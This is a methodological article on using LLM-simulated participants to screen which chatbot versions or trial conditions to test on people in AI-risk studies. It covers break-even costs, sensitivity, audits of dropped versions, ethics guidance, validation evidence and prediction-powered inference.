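The break-even value helps a team decide whether to test fewer versions, but it doesn't show that a simulator should choose which ones to drop. Dropping 27 versions at random would lose, on average, 5.4 of the eight that work, while the screen with a specificity of 0.80 loses 1.5. The simulation keeps 3.9 more working versions than random selection for £1,600, or about £400 each, which is cheap. With a specificity of 0.17, the simulator does slightly worse than chance, so the team would get no benefit from paying for it.

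### Laboratory trials and severe harms

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Dropping a group of 77 of the 153 novices would have saved much less than half of that, because most of the costs were fixed. The main cost that grows with each group is probably participants' time. At an assumed $20 an hour, paying 77 people for the trial's 39 four-hour sessions would cost about $240,000.

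Suppose a team drops one such group because simulated novices showed no uplift. If one in five candidate groups has a real effect, and the screen has sensitivity 0.81 and specificity 0.80, the probability that the dropped group has a real effect is 5.6%. The break-even value is then $240,000 / 0.056, or about $4.3 million. If the simulator is no better than chance, the probability stays at 20% and the break-even value falls to $1.2 million. The lower figure seems safer to plan on, since no published work has measured how well simulators predict uplift in a laboratory.

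Even $4.3 million could be too little when the harm is severe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Suppose that likelihood is normally 1% and an outbreak would cost $10 billion. Doubling the likelihood would add $100 million of expected harm. If discovering the uplift led to safeguards that removed 5% of this added harm, the discovery would be worth $5 million. These inputs are invented, but they show that missing a severe harm can outweigh the savings. V also depends on someone acting on the result, so it is very small if no developer or government would respond.

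### Time

AI models change so quickly that time can matter more than money. METR reports that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new frontier models appeared while the biology trial was running. The Center for Global Development notes that some trials take two years or longer.

Dropping conditions does little to solve this, because the groups in a trial usually run at the same time, so an eight-week trial takes eight weeks whether it has two groups or six. More of the time goes into preparation. METR says the biology trial occupied four people for over a year, including designing and piloting tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting. It considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost.

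Simulation could shorten some of that preparation. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies. One suggested using AI agents in pilots to test protocols quickly. Paskov and colleagues add that the agents could expose fragile tasks and unintended shortcuts, but should complement human participants. A team can also rerun a simulated pilot whenever a new model appears, while a human study needs new participants each time, as another interviewee pointed out. The simulated results could help the team decide which new model most needs a human trial.

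### Fewer people exposed

Screening also reduces the number of people exposed to manipulation. With a specificity of 0.80, the number who talk to one of the forty chatbots falls from 16,000 to about 5,200, a drop of 68%. However, most of the people spared would have talked to a version that does nothing. If every working version moves its users' beliefs by 5 points, the total change in beliefs across all participants falls by only 19%, the share of working versions that the screen wrongly rejects, and a screen that rejected none of them would not reduce this harm at all.

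The other people spared still benefit, because a failed attempt at manipulation can upset someone, and anyone who sees dangerous material in a study may learn something they shouldn't. But a team applying for ethics approval should not claim that using 68% fewer participants reduces harm by the same proportion.

### What ethics guidance says

Professional guidance generally accepts simulation as preparation but is much more cautious about using it to replace people. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) *Code of Ethics* (2026) defines participants as human beings and treats AI-generated responses separately. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for AAPOR, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI they consider. They see particularly serious risks in using them beyond clearly labelled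 pretests, pilots and exploratory work.

Screening is hard to place on this scale because it is a kind of pilot, but simulated participants effectively replace people in the conditions that the team drops.

Review boards mainly protect individual participants, which simulations don't have. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) argues that institutions should therefore also ask whether simulation suits the question and the population, what validation with people it needs, how researchers will report the findings, and whether the work could harm the groups it simulates. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) recommends using simulation to refine protocols and identify risks, but warns that researchers could misuse it to bypass real participants.

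Consent can be an issue too. The Insights Association's *Code in Action*, guidance for market researchers, points out that people may not expect their data to help create simulated respondents. A team that builds personas from old interviews may need to ask the interviewees for consent again.

### Studying the people most at risk

Simulating a study first seems most justified when taking part could hurt someone. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) accepts some use of simulated participants in such cases and in pilots, although it finds that models misrepresent identity groups and make their members too alike.

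The objection is that researchers will then learn least about the people in most danger. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* describes proposals to use simulated participants in research on suicide. Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, told the magazine this was "so incredibly risky", and the article warns that unrepresentative answers could misinform treatments and policies. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, cautions against relying on simulations where they could lead to harm, and warns that marginalised communities could lose the chance to shape decisions that affect them. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that replacing participants conflicts with the aim of representing and including them.

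Rothschild and colleagues also suspect that models are least accurate at simulating the populations that cost most to reach. If they are right, a team that applies the decision rule with the same V for everyone will have the strongest financial reason to screen where its simulator is worst. Suppose that people with a history of psychosis cost £100 each to recruit and support, and that the screen's sensitivity for them is 0.42 instead of 0.81. At a specificity of 0.80, the screen would lose 4.6 of the eight working versions, three times as many as before. Yet the break-even value would rise from £73,000 to about £260,000, because the savings grow faster than the losses.

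The team should therefore set V separately for vulnerable people, according to how badly a missed effect could hurt them. A chatbot that worsens delusions may do far more damage than one that shifts an opinion by 5 points. If testing it on people would be too dangerous, the team can look for other evidence, such as clinical reports.

### Finding a harmful version and ruling one out

The acceptable number of missed effects also depends on what the team wants to claim. Suppose there are k harmful versions, and the screen keeps each with probability s, independently of the others. Then

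chance of keeping at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

chance of keeping all of them = s^k.

With eight harmful versions, the two probabilities are very different:

| Sensitivity (s) | Keeps at least one | Keeps all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 98.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.81 | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | 66% |

A team that only wants to show that persuasive chatbots are possible needs one good example, so even a poor screen may be enough. To have a 95% chance of keeping all eight real effects, a team would need a screen with a sensitivity of about 0.994.

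The search for one good example is more likely to fail if the simulator's mistakes are correlated. If all eight chatbots rely on friendship and the simulator either responds to friendship or doesn't, the screen will keep all eight or none. With a sensitivity of 0.81, it would then have a 19% chance of keeping none. The risk is also higher for a team looking for the *most* persuasive message, unless the next-best version is nearly as strong.

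Now suppose that only one of the forty versions is harmful and the team wants to know whether all forty are safe. A human study of every version, with 80% power, has a 20% chance of missing the harmful one. Adding a screen with a sensitivity of 0.81 raises that chance to 1 − 0.81 × 0.80, or about 35%. Recruiting more people can bring the 20% close to zero, but with the screen, the chance of missing the harmful version cannot fall below 19%.

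Hullman and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory research, where unvalidated simulations can be useful, from confirmatory claims, where such simulations offer no statistical guarantee. "None of these versions is harmful" is a confirmatory claim. A simulator's past accuracy supports such a claim least when the harm is new. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that there is less reason to trust simulated responses the further a treatment departs from those already tested.

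Human studies leave some effects untested even without screening. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on others. Screening with simulated participants leaves more effects untested.

### Spending the savings on larger samples

The team could instead spend the savings on more participants for the surviving versions. With a specificity of 0.80, about 13 versions survive, so the original total of 16,400 participants would allow about 1,170 per group. The table shows how many of the eight working versions each plan would detect on average.

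| Plan | People per group | Detected if they move people 5 points | Detected if they move people 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all forty | 400 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Screen and keep the savings | 400 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Screen and recruit more people | 1,170 | 6.5 | 4.4 |

For 5-point effects, the extra participants only make up for the working versions that were screened out, though they also reduce the 95% margin of error from 3.5 points to about 2.0. If the screen's specificity were 0.17, the team would have only about 480 people per group and would detect 5.7 working versions, fewer than without a screen.

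Larger samples help much more when effects are small. The last column assumes that the screen's sensitivity is still 0.81 for 2.5-point effects, which is optimistic because simulators tend to miss small effects more often. But the larger, screened study would detect more of these effects than the unscreened one as long as sensitivity stayed above roughly 0.37.

This plan loses the ethical benefit of screening, because the same number of people take part and the number who talk to a version that works rises from 3,200 to about 7,600.

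## Checking a simulator and auditing what it screened out

A screen's usefulness depends heavily on its sensitivity. To gather evidence about that sensitivity, a team can run the simulator on experiments with known human results before screening, and test a small random sample of the dropped versions on people afterward.

### Realistic answers are weak evidence

The easiest check is to compare simulated answers with real ones, but a simulator can give realistic answers and still get treatment effects badly wrong. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and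 score on a task that could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji made the same predictions with two ordinary regression methods fitted to human data. Errors below are on 100-point scales.

| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Average error in a treatment effect | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors on treatment effects were twice as large. A researcher who checked only individual answers would have missed how much worse the models were on treatment effects.

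Choosing a prompt for realism can make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts on the control group, as a team would have to before running its experiment. Showing the model answers from six similar participants gave the most realistic results for all three models, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error on the tree-planting task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which made the model reason through the person's values and beliefs before answering, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations. It didn't consistently make answers more realistic, so a team judging by realism could easily have rejected it.

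Across countries, the correlation between errors in answers and errors in effects was only 0.10. This is weaker evidence than the prompt comparison, because the average country had only about 80 people per condition, so the effects measured in humans were noisy.

Li and Ji suspect that the models partly inferred behaviour from attitudes. The correlation between belief and tree-planting was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in the basic GPT simulation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the values-and-beliefs prompt raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effect estimates. Two more climate experiments, with 20,785 people, also showed no consistent link between realism and accurate effect estimates. Larger models and other topics remain untested.

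Consistent answers across repeat runs don't show that a simulator matches people. Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 simulated samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research centre blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises the results. When the researchers generated respondents in simple batches, repeat runs passed 59% of consistency checks on average. When they first created varied personas and then expanded them into a larger sample, the figure rose to 86%, almost the same as the 87% for people. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 50% in nearly all the simulated samples. The human samples agreed well with each other, so noisy human data can't explain the gap.

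### Known effects, nulls and reversals

A better check is whether the simulator reproduces the results of experiments like the planned one. The forty-chatbot team could collect past studies in which persuasive messages worked, studies in which they had almost no effect in large samples, and studies in which a small change reversed an effect.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called HumanStudy-Bench. It reruns 12 classic experiments on simulated participants and scores 45 hypotheses that later human research supported. The study tested ten models, mostly small or inexpensive, each with four kinds of persona. Where people had shown an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. A screen that missed known effects that often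 would have a sensitivity of about 0.5, well below the 0.81 in the earlier examples. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, excluding very small human effects.

One of the experiments illustrates a known reversal, in which people tend to choose a safe option when a problem describes outcomes as gains and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. Most simulations favoured the safe option in both versions. A simulator that always prefers the safe option would pass a check that used only the gains version.

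The checks need to resemble the planned study because simulators' accuracy varies so much between topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to act as a participant, scored 0.62 on social psychology and 0.26 on strategic games in HumanStudy-Bench, which rates agreement with human conclusions from 0 to 1. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* found that experiments in which several people interact were harder to simulate than those in which one person makes a decision. A team studying chatbots should therefore check its simulator on past conversations as well as on messages that people read once. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models differ in how strongly they respond to treatments, and recommends checking each model on each hypothesis.

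A simulator's sensitivity remains quite uncertain after only a handful of successes. If it detects all k known effects in a representative set, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/k), which is 74% for ten effects and 81% for 14.

### When a useless simulator would pass

Some checks are so easy that a simulator could pass by ignoring the treatment. Shao and colleagues examined tests that count a simulated effect as a match if it falls within a chosen margin of the human effect, after allowing for uncertainty. A prediction of zero passes whenever

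|human effect| + 1.645 × its standard error < margin.

Suppose the forty-chatbot team sets a margin of 5 points and checks its simulator against a past study with 400 people per group, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. A simulator that ignores the message predicts no effect. It passes if the human effect was 1 point, because the left side is 1 + 2.9 = 3.9, but fails if the human effect was 5 points, because the left side is then 7.9.

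This problem affects much of the published evidence. In the archive of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 matched the human effect in 58 of 156 comparisons at a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. Predicting zero every time would also have matched 42 of those 58. A simulator that ignored every treatment but had the same amount of random noise as GPT-4 would be expected to match about 61 of the 156. The evidence that GPT-4 detected real effects comes from the comparisons where predicting zero fails.

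The human study also has to be large enough. With two equal groups, an independent simulation can pass at a margin of 0.20 standard deviations only if the study had more than about 136 people per group. A margin of 0.10 requires more than about 540 per group. Known nulls also need to come from large enough studies, because a small study may miss a real effect.

Simulated participants can also start too close to the top of a scale to show the full effect seen in humans. Shao and colleagues found this when they simulated five-person discussions. In the human experiment, adding a language model as facilitator led groups to mention 2.9 more of 30 relevant facts. Groups played by Claude Sonnet 5.5 already mentioned 27.2 facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.8. Similarly, if simulated participants already rate their agreement at 97 out of 100 before the chat, no chatbot can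 raise that rating by 5 points.

A team can also check a simulator without human data by reversing an intervention's argument and seeing whether the simulated effects shift accordingly. Li and Ji did this with three of the climate interventions. In the GPT simulations, the effects on attitudes generally moved as expected, but the effects on tree-planting changed in no consistent direction. A simulator that fails this test has a serious problem, but one that passes may still get the size of the effect wrong.

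### Whether past accuracy carries over

If the simulator passes these checks, a team can use it to estimate effects in a new experiment under two assumptions, which Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify set out in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026). An A/B test randomly shows users one of two versions of something. Let W be the condition, X what the team knows about a participant, Y* the simulated answer and Y the real one.

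*Surrogacy* means that the simulated answer captures everything about the condition that matters for the real answer. For an average effect, this requires

E[Y | W, X, Y*] = E[Y | X, Y*].

Suppose a simulator predicts a rating of 55 for similar participants whether they talk to a friendly chatbot or a statistical one. Surrogacy requires that the average real ratings for the two chatbots also match. If real people give an average of 60 after the friendly chatbot and 55 after the statistical one, surrogacy fails, because friendliness affects people in a way that the simulated rating doesn't capture.

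*Comparability* means that simulated answers relate to real ones in the new study the same way they did in the human data the team used to learn that relationship. If 10 simulated points corresponded to 5 real points in the earlier data, they must also correspond to 5 in the new study.

Screening only requires the simulator to rank the versions correctly, but even that ranking can be wrong if the simulator misses a strategy that only some versions use.

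Researchers can test surrogacy on past experiments by learning how simulated responses relate to human ones in some of the data, predicting the human average in each condition in the rest, and checking whether the errors average zero. Persson and colleagues did this with headlines from the website Upworthy, using 417 tests in which only one of two headlines was a question. GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions recovered 39% of the effect on clicks. A linear correction failed the surrogacy test, while two more flexible methods passed. Persson and colleagues conclude that the flexible methods close the gap. Those methods' estimates were only 62% and 68% of the human effect, though the remaining difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

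A simulator's success on old treatments can't establish surrogacy for a new one. If no past chatbot tried to befriend its users, the past data contain no information about whether the simulator captures the effect of friendship. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with invented data, but the example isn't very convincing because their corrected estimate was off by almost as much for an old treatment (0.12 too high, with a true effect of 0.30) as for a new one (0.14 too low, with a true effect of 0.72). The argument holds without the example, and the limitation is serious for AI safety, where teams often want to study a kind of system that people haven't used before. Spotify adds that a relationship learned with one model may stop holding when the provider updates it, so a team should repeat its checks after every update.

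### Amazon's test on past experiments

A company with a large archive of past experiments can check its simulator against many similar ones. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 of Amazon's past marketing tests, using 1,000 simulated customers per test, each based on a real customer from that test. Their framework separates the simulator's bias from the error caused by simulating too few customers. Simulating more customers reduces only the latter.

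The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of tests. If its mistakes were equally common for helpful and harmful changes, a team that dropped every change with a negative simulated effect would lose about 30% of the helpful ones. When Hut and Masoero sorted the results into "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", the simulated category matched the historical one 41% of the time, versus 33% for random guessing.

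The paper also reports correcting the simulator with data on customers' behaviour from before each test, which cut the squared error about 77-fold in 16 tests. Most of the real effects were small, however, so a prediction of zero might also have scored well. The paper doesn't make that comparison or report whether the correction improved decisions. It warns that screening could filter out changes that help customers whom the simulator represents poorly.

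### Auditing a random share of the dropped versions

Even a well-tested simulator can fail on the new study, and the team can't tell what it missed from the human results for the surviving versions. To look for these mistakes, the team can run an *audit*, in which it picks some of the dropped versions at random and tests them on people as if they had passed.

Let q be the share of dropped versions that work. If the team audits m of them, the chance that none of those m works is about (1 − q)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on q when no audited version shows an effect:

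q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

For m = 10, the bound is 26%, assuming that an audit always detects a real effect. If an audit has 80% power, the team has to divide the bound by 0.8, which gives 32%.

The table is for the screen with a specificity of 0.80, which drops 27 of the 40 chatbots and saves 10,800 participants. Each audit uses 400 people.

| Versions audited | Upper bound, perfect audits | Upper bound, 80% power | Share of the savings used |
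|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 56% | 19% |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 37% |
| 20 | 14% | 17% | 74% |

The formula slightly overstates the upper bound here because ten is a large share of 27. If ten audits with 80% power find no working versions, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of seven working versions among the 27. Since the screen kept about 6.5 working versions, its sensitivity could still be as low as just under 50%.

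The audit can also produce false alarms. Even if none of the ten audited versions works, there is a 22% chance that at least one will appear to persuade people. The team should therefore retest any apparent hit on new participants before concluding that the screen failed.

Misses may cluster in one strategy, so the team should draw some of the audited versions at random from each strategy. The team can also use the audits to check how well the simulator ranks versions across the whole range, which it can't do with only the versions that passed the screen.

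### When an audit uses up the savings

Auditing m of D dropped versions uses m/D of the participants saved by screening, so auditing all of them uses as many participants as not screening. The least specific screen drops only seven versions, and a team that audited all seven would still have paid for the simulation. Getting the upper bound below 5% would take 59 audits, even if they were all perfect, which is more than the number of chatbots.

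Auditing more versions with fewer people each makes better use of the same number of participants. If a team runs 20 audits of 200 people instead of ten of 400, and keeps the control group at 400, the power to detect a 5-point effect falls to about 64%. But the upper bound improves from 32% to 22% because the team tests twice as many versions.

A team can also pool audits from several studies. Two audits in each of ten studies give 20, and if none of them finds an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 14%. Pooling works only if the simulator, the screening rule and the type of study stay much the same.

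Persson and colleagues describe how to choose the size of a human pilot by minimising its cost plus the expected loss from a wrong decision. A larger pilot is worth paying for when a mistake would be serious or the treatment is unlike earlier ones. The same reasoning applies to audits, so an audit of a screen for dangerous manipulation could reasonably use most of the savings from simulation.

### Ways to miss fewer effects

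The simplest remedy is to keep more versions. With a correlation of 0.5, keeping the top half instead of the top quarter raises the chance of keeping a very persuasive chatbot from 65% to 88%. But if the team makes room for the extra versions by halving each group to 200 people, the human study is less likely to detect the effect, and the chance of both keeping and detecting the chatbot falls slightly, from 58% to 54%. With a correlation of 0.2, the same change raises that chance from 35% to 41%, so a looser threshold helps more when the simulator is poor. These figures come from the ranking model and have not been checked in a real screen.

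A team could also drop a version only when simulators from two model families agree. If each simulator independently misses 19% of working versions, both will miss the same one only 3.6% of the time, and the team will drop about 21 versions instead of 27. If the simulators tend to miss the same versions, though, the gain could disappear. Liu and colleagues didn't test this rule, but they did test a mixture that drew each simulated participant at random from one of their ten models. The mixture scored 0.522 on agreement with human conclusions, higher than nine of the ten single models. Combining models therefore seems useful, but a large error remains, since repeating the human studies would be expected to score about 0.848.

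Averaging simulated and human forecasts has better support, since it has already improved predictions of real experiments.

The team could let experts rescue versions they think the simulator misjudged. A rescue can't cause a miss, but it requires another 400 participants. If 1.5 of the 27 dropped versions work, one rescued at random has a 5.6% chance of working, and experts need to do better than that to be worth consulting. The team can check whether they do by comparing the success rate of rescued versions with that of randomly audited ones. None of the simulation studies described here tested expert rescues.

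The most reliable alternative is a *staged trial*, in which the team tests every chatbot on a small number of people and drops the weakest early. In the table, the team keeps ten chatbots after the first stage and brings each up to 400 people. The totals include a control group of 400, and the last column gives the chance of keeping a chatbot that is two standard deviations above average.

| First stage | Total participants | Chance of keeping it |
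|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a correlation of 0.48 | 4,400 | 63% |
| 50 people per version | 5,900 | 67% |
| 100 people per version | 7,400 | 81% |
| 100 people per version, plus the simulator | 7,400 | 86% |
| 200 people per version | 10,400 | 92% |

The fourth row assumes that the simulator's errors are independent of chance variation among participants. With 100 people per version, the trial uses less than half of the 16,400 people needed to test everything fully, and it tests every strategy on real people. It also exposes more people to manipulation than a simulated screen does. Selecting strategies by their first-stage human results inflates the effect estimates from that stage for the strategies that pass, so the team should either estimate effects from new participants alone or use a method that corrects for the selection.

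Medical researchers already use trials like this, called multi-arm multi-stage trials. None of the simulation studies here compared such a trial with a simulated screen. This design suits studies of ten-minute chats better than eight-week laboratory trials, where a second stage could double the time.

### What to preregister

A team should decide how it will judge the simulator before seeing any predictions. Shao and colleagues calculated how often a simulator that ignored every treatment would beat a prediction of zero. The expected number was 1.6 of the 156 comparisons with a fixed margin, but about 49 if researchers could choose a different margin for each comparison afterwards.

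Before collecting human data, the team should also register:

- every version it dropped, with its simulated effect and the rule that excluded it;
- how many dropped versions it will audit, how it will draw them at random, and how many people each will get;
- what counts as a hit, and how it will retest one;
- which versions experts rescued, and why;
- what it will do if an audit finds a real effect, such as testing every dropped version that uses the same strategy.

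The last item matters because a single hit raises the upper bound on the share of dropped versions that work. If one of ten perfect audits finds an effect, the bound is 39%, compared with 26% if none do.

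## Combining simulated and human responses without dropping conditions

A team can also run every condition with people and use a simulator's predictions of each participant's answer to make the estimates from the human data more precise. A biased simulator may then add little precision, but it can't cause the team to drop a condition.

### Correcting a simulated average

Suppose 400 people talk to version 12 of the chatbot. The simulator predicts how far each of them will move, using only what the team knew about them beforehand. It makes the same prediction for thousands of similar people who won't talk to version 12, such as the participants assigned to other versions. The team then calculates

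corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) for the 400.

In the earlier example, the simulator predicted a 5-point change for both version 12 and the control group, but people actually moved 7 and 2 points. Chance variation aside, the correction recovers the 5-point difference the simulator missed. For version 12, the 400 people moved 2 points more than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 5 + 2 = 7. The control group moved 3 points less, so its corrected estimate is 5 − 3 = 2.

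The size of the simulator's bias doesn't matter. If the simulator overstates every answer by 10 points, the first term rises by 10 and the second falls by 10. The 400 must be a random sample of the people the simulator made predictions for, and random assignment ensures that here.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. Survey statisticians had used the same formula for decades, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*.

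### How much precision the predictions add

With a very large pool of predictions, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap between human answers and predictions. Let σ be the standard deviation of human answers, σ_f that of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between the two within a condition. The variance of the gap is

σ² + σ_f² − 2ρσσ_f.

If the two standard deviations are equal, this variance is 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. A correlation of 0.4 would make the estimate's variance 20% higher than if the team had ignored the simulator.

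The solution is to give the predictions a weight, w:

corrected average = human average + w × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the 400).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. If the simulator expected the 400 to move 1 point further than everyone else, the sample probably contains slightly more persuadable people than usual, so the estimate comes down by w points. The variance is smallest when w = ρσ/σ_f, and it then equals the ordinary variance multiplied by

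1 − ρ².

The required sample shrinks by the same factor. For an effect of d = 0.2, where a team would normally need 393 people per group, the savings are:

| Correlation (ρ) | People per group | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 393 | none |
| 0.2 | 377 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 330 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 252 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 141 | 64% |

The weight w also corrects for simulated participants who are too alike. If the predictions have half the human spread, w doubles. Variance compression ruins a power analysis but does no harm here, as long as the predictions still separate people who will change a lot from people who won't.

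This correlation measures how well a simulator tells people apart within a condition, which the correction depends on. Screening depends instead on how well the simulator ranks conditions. Simulators are often much worse at telling people apart than at ranking conditions, and this was true of the twins that Kirk and colleagues built.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducing average effects from predicting individual answers. Randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the people in each condition would leave the averages and the treatment effect unchanged but remove any information about individuals. Wang and colleagues found something close to this when they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with digital twins. The twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average,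 and newer models or richer personas didn't reliably reduce the number of human participants needed.

### Treatment effects and budgets

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, applied prediction-powered inference to social science experiments. They treat human answers as the standard and predictions as extra information of unknown quality. They express the benefit as an *effective sample size*, the number of people who would give the same precision without predictions. With a large pool of predictions, the effective sample size is n/(1 − ρ²).

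In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derived a family of unbiased estimators of the treatment effect in randomised trials. Some use one weight for the whole trial. Others give each group its own weight, which helps if the simulator predicts answers better for the control group than for the people who used the chatbot. In the most flexible kind, the simulator predicts every person's answer under both conditions. The two predictions share much of their noise, and the shared noise cancels when the team subtracts one from the other, so a smaller pool is enough.

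The team has to divide its money between people and predictions. The best number of extra predictions per human participant is roughly

ρ/√(1 − ρ²) × √(cost of a person / cost of a prediction).

At the earlier prices of £10.40 per person and about 4p per simulated conversation, a correlation of 0.4 calls for about seven simulated conversations per person. The team would reach the same precision for about 11% less money. This is smaller than the 16% saving in people because the simulated conversations cost money and the pool of them is finite.

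The software that accompanies the estimators does this calculation from pilot data. In the example in van Loon and Kanopka's *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), $5,000 pays for either 1,000 participants, or 970 participants and predictions for another 7,500. The second option cuts the variance by 48%. However, the example uses invented data in which the predictions correlate with the answers at about 0.64 and 0.77, far higher than for most simulators.

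Planning also requires a value for ρ before the trial. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) bases the sample size on this correlation, but a small pilot estimates it imprecisely. If 50 people give a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.61, so the saving could be anywhere from 2% to 37%. It would be safer to recruit as if the saving were small, since a higher correlation would then only make the estimate more precise.

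### Savings in real experiments

The measured gains from adding simulated responses are usually modest. In the largest example, which Hullman and colleagues describe, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues found gains of up to 14% in two social surveys.

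*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) combines predictions from several models and reruns published experiments on small random subsets of their participants. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) puts the predictions into an ordinary regression alongside the condition, and the regression automatically estimates how much weight to give them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) tests whether predictions add anything to the background data researchers already have. The table converts the results to the share of participants a team could do without.

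| Study | Outcome | Compared with | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | Human data alone | Up to 11% |
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues | Experiments cut to 75 people | Human data alone | Up to 20% |
| Arbour and colleagues | Choosing green energy | No adjustment | 14% |
| Arbour and colleagues | Organ donation | No adjustment | 2% |
| Arbour and colleagues | Website visits after an email | No adjustment | 1% |
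| Arbour and colleagues | Conversions on an online platform | No adjustment | 1% |
| Lowe and colleagues | Reoffending | Adjusting for existing data | None |
| Lowe and colleagues | Algebra scores | Adjusting for existing data | 3% |
| Lowe and colleagues | Citations of scientific papers | Adjusting for existing data | Up to about 33% |

The correction also protected against a bad simulator in the green energy experiment. The treatment made people 25 percentage points more likely to choose green energy. When Arbour and colleagues filled in each person's missing answer with the model's prediction, they got an effect of −20 points. The regression used the same predictions and still gave 25. Forcing the weight to 1 kept the estimate unbiased but raised its variance by 8% here and by 36% in the organ donation experiment.

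Background data that is easy to collect often provides most of the reduction in variance. On the online platform, adjusting for each user's earlier conversions cut the variance by 15.5%, and adding the model's predictions increased the reduction only to 16.4%. De Bartolomeis and colleagues similarly found that the gain over ordinary adjustment fell to 2–3% in their larger samples, which had up to 200 people. The forty-chatbot team already has everyone's first rating, so it should check how much the simulator improves on adjusting for that rating alone.

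The citation study did best because it had text that ordinary statistics couldn't easily use. Lowe and colleagues gave a small model pairs of abstracts and asked which paper would be cited more and which was better on qualities such as writing. The model's judgements of quality helped more than its direct guesses about citations, which is some evidence that it wasn't relying on memorised citation counts for these 2007 papers. A team studying persuasion could get similar text by asking participants to explain their view before the chat. Comparing people in pairs may also help when a simulator gives everyone the same answer, as happened when Lowe and colleagues asked about defendants individually and the model predicted that none would reoffend.

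None of these experiments involved a conversation with a chatbot, so the saving in a manipulation study is unknown. Hullman and colleagues also question whether the extra work is worthwhile, since a team with enough human data to estimate the correction reliably may not need the predictions.

### Grouping similar people before randomisation

The simulator can also help assign participants to groups before the trial starts. Gui and Kim (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Improve Experimental Design*, had a model predict each participant's outcome with and without the treatment, then sorted people by the sum of the two predictions. They paired people who were next to each other in this order and randomly assigned one of each pair to the treatment. The two groups start out more alike, and a poor prediction can't bias the result because treatment is still assigned at random. In the forty-chatbot study,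 the team would form blocks of 41 similar people and randomly assign one person from each block to each group. It would have to collect everyone's background data before assigning anyone, which may require a separate first session.

In tests based on four published economics experiments, pairing people by the simulated score reduced the mean squared error by 11% to 52% compared with simple randomisation. These figures are probably too high, because Gui and Kim drew each test sample with replacement. More than half of the people could therefore be paired with an exact copy of themselves, which can't happen in a real study. Adding the simulated score to pairing on background data reduced the error by a further 3% to 13%. This comparison is fairer because both designs benefit from the duplicates.

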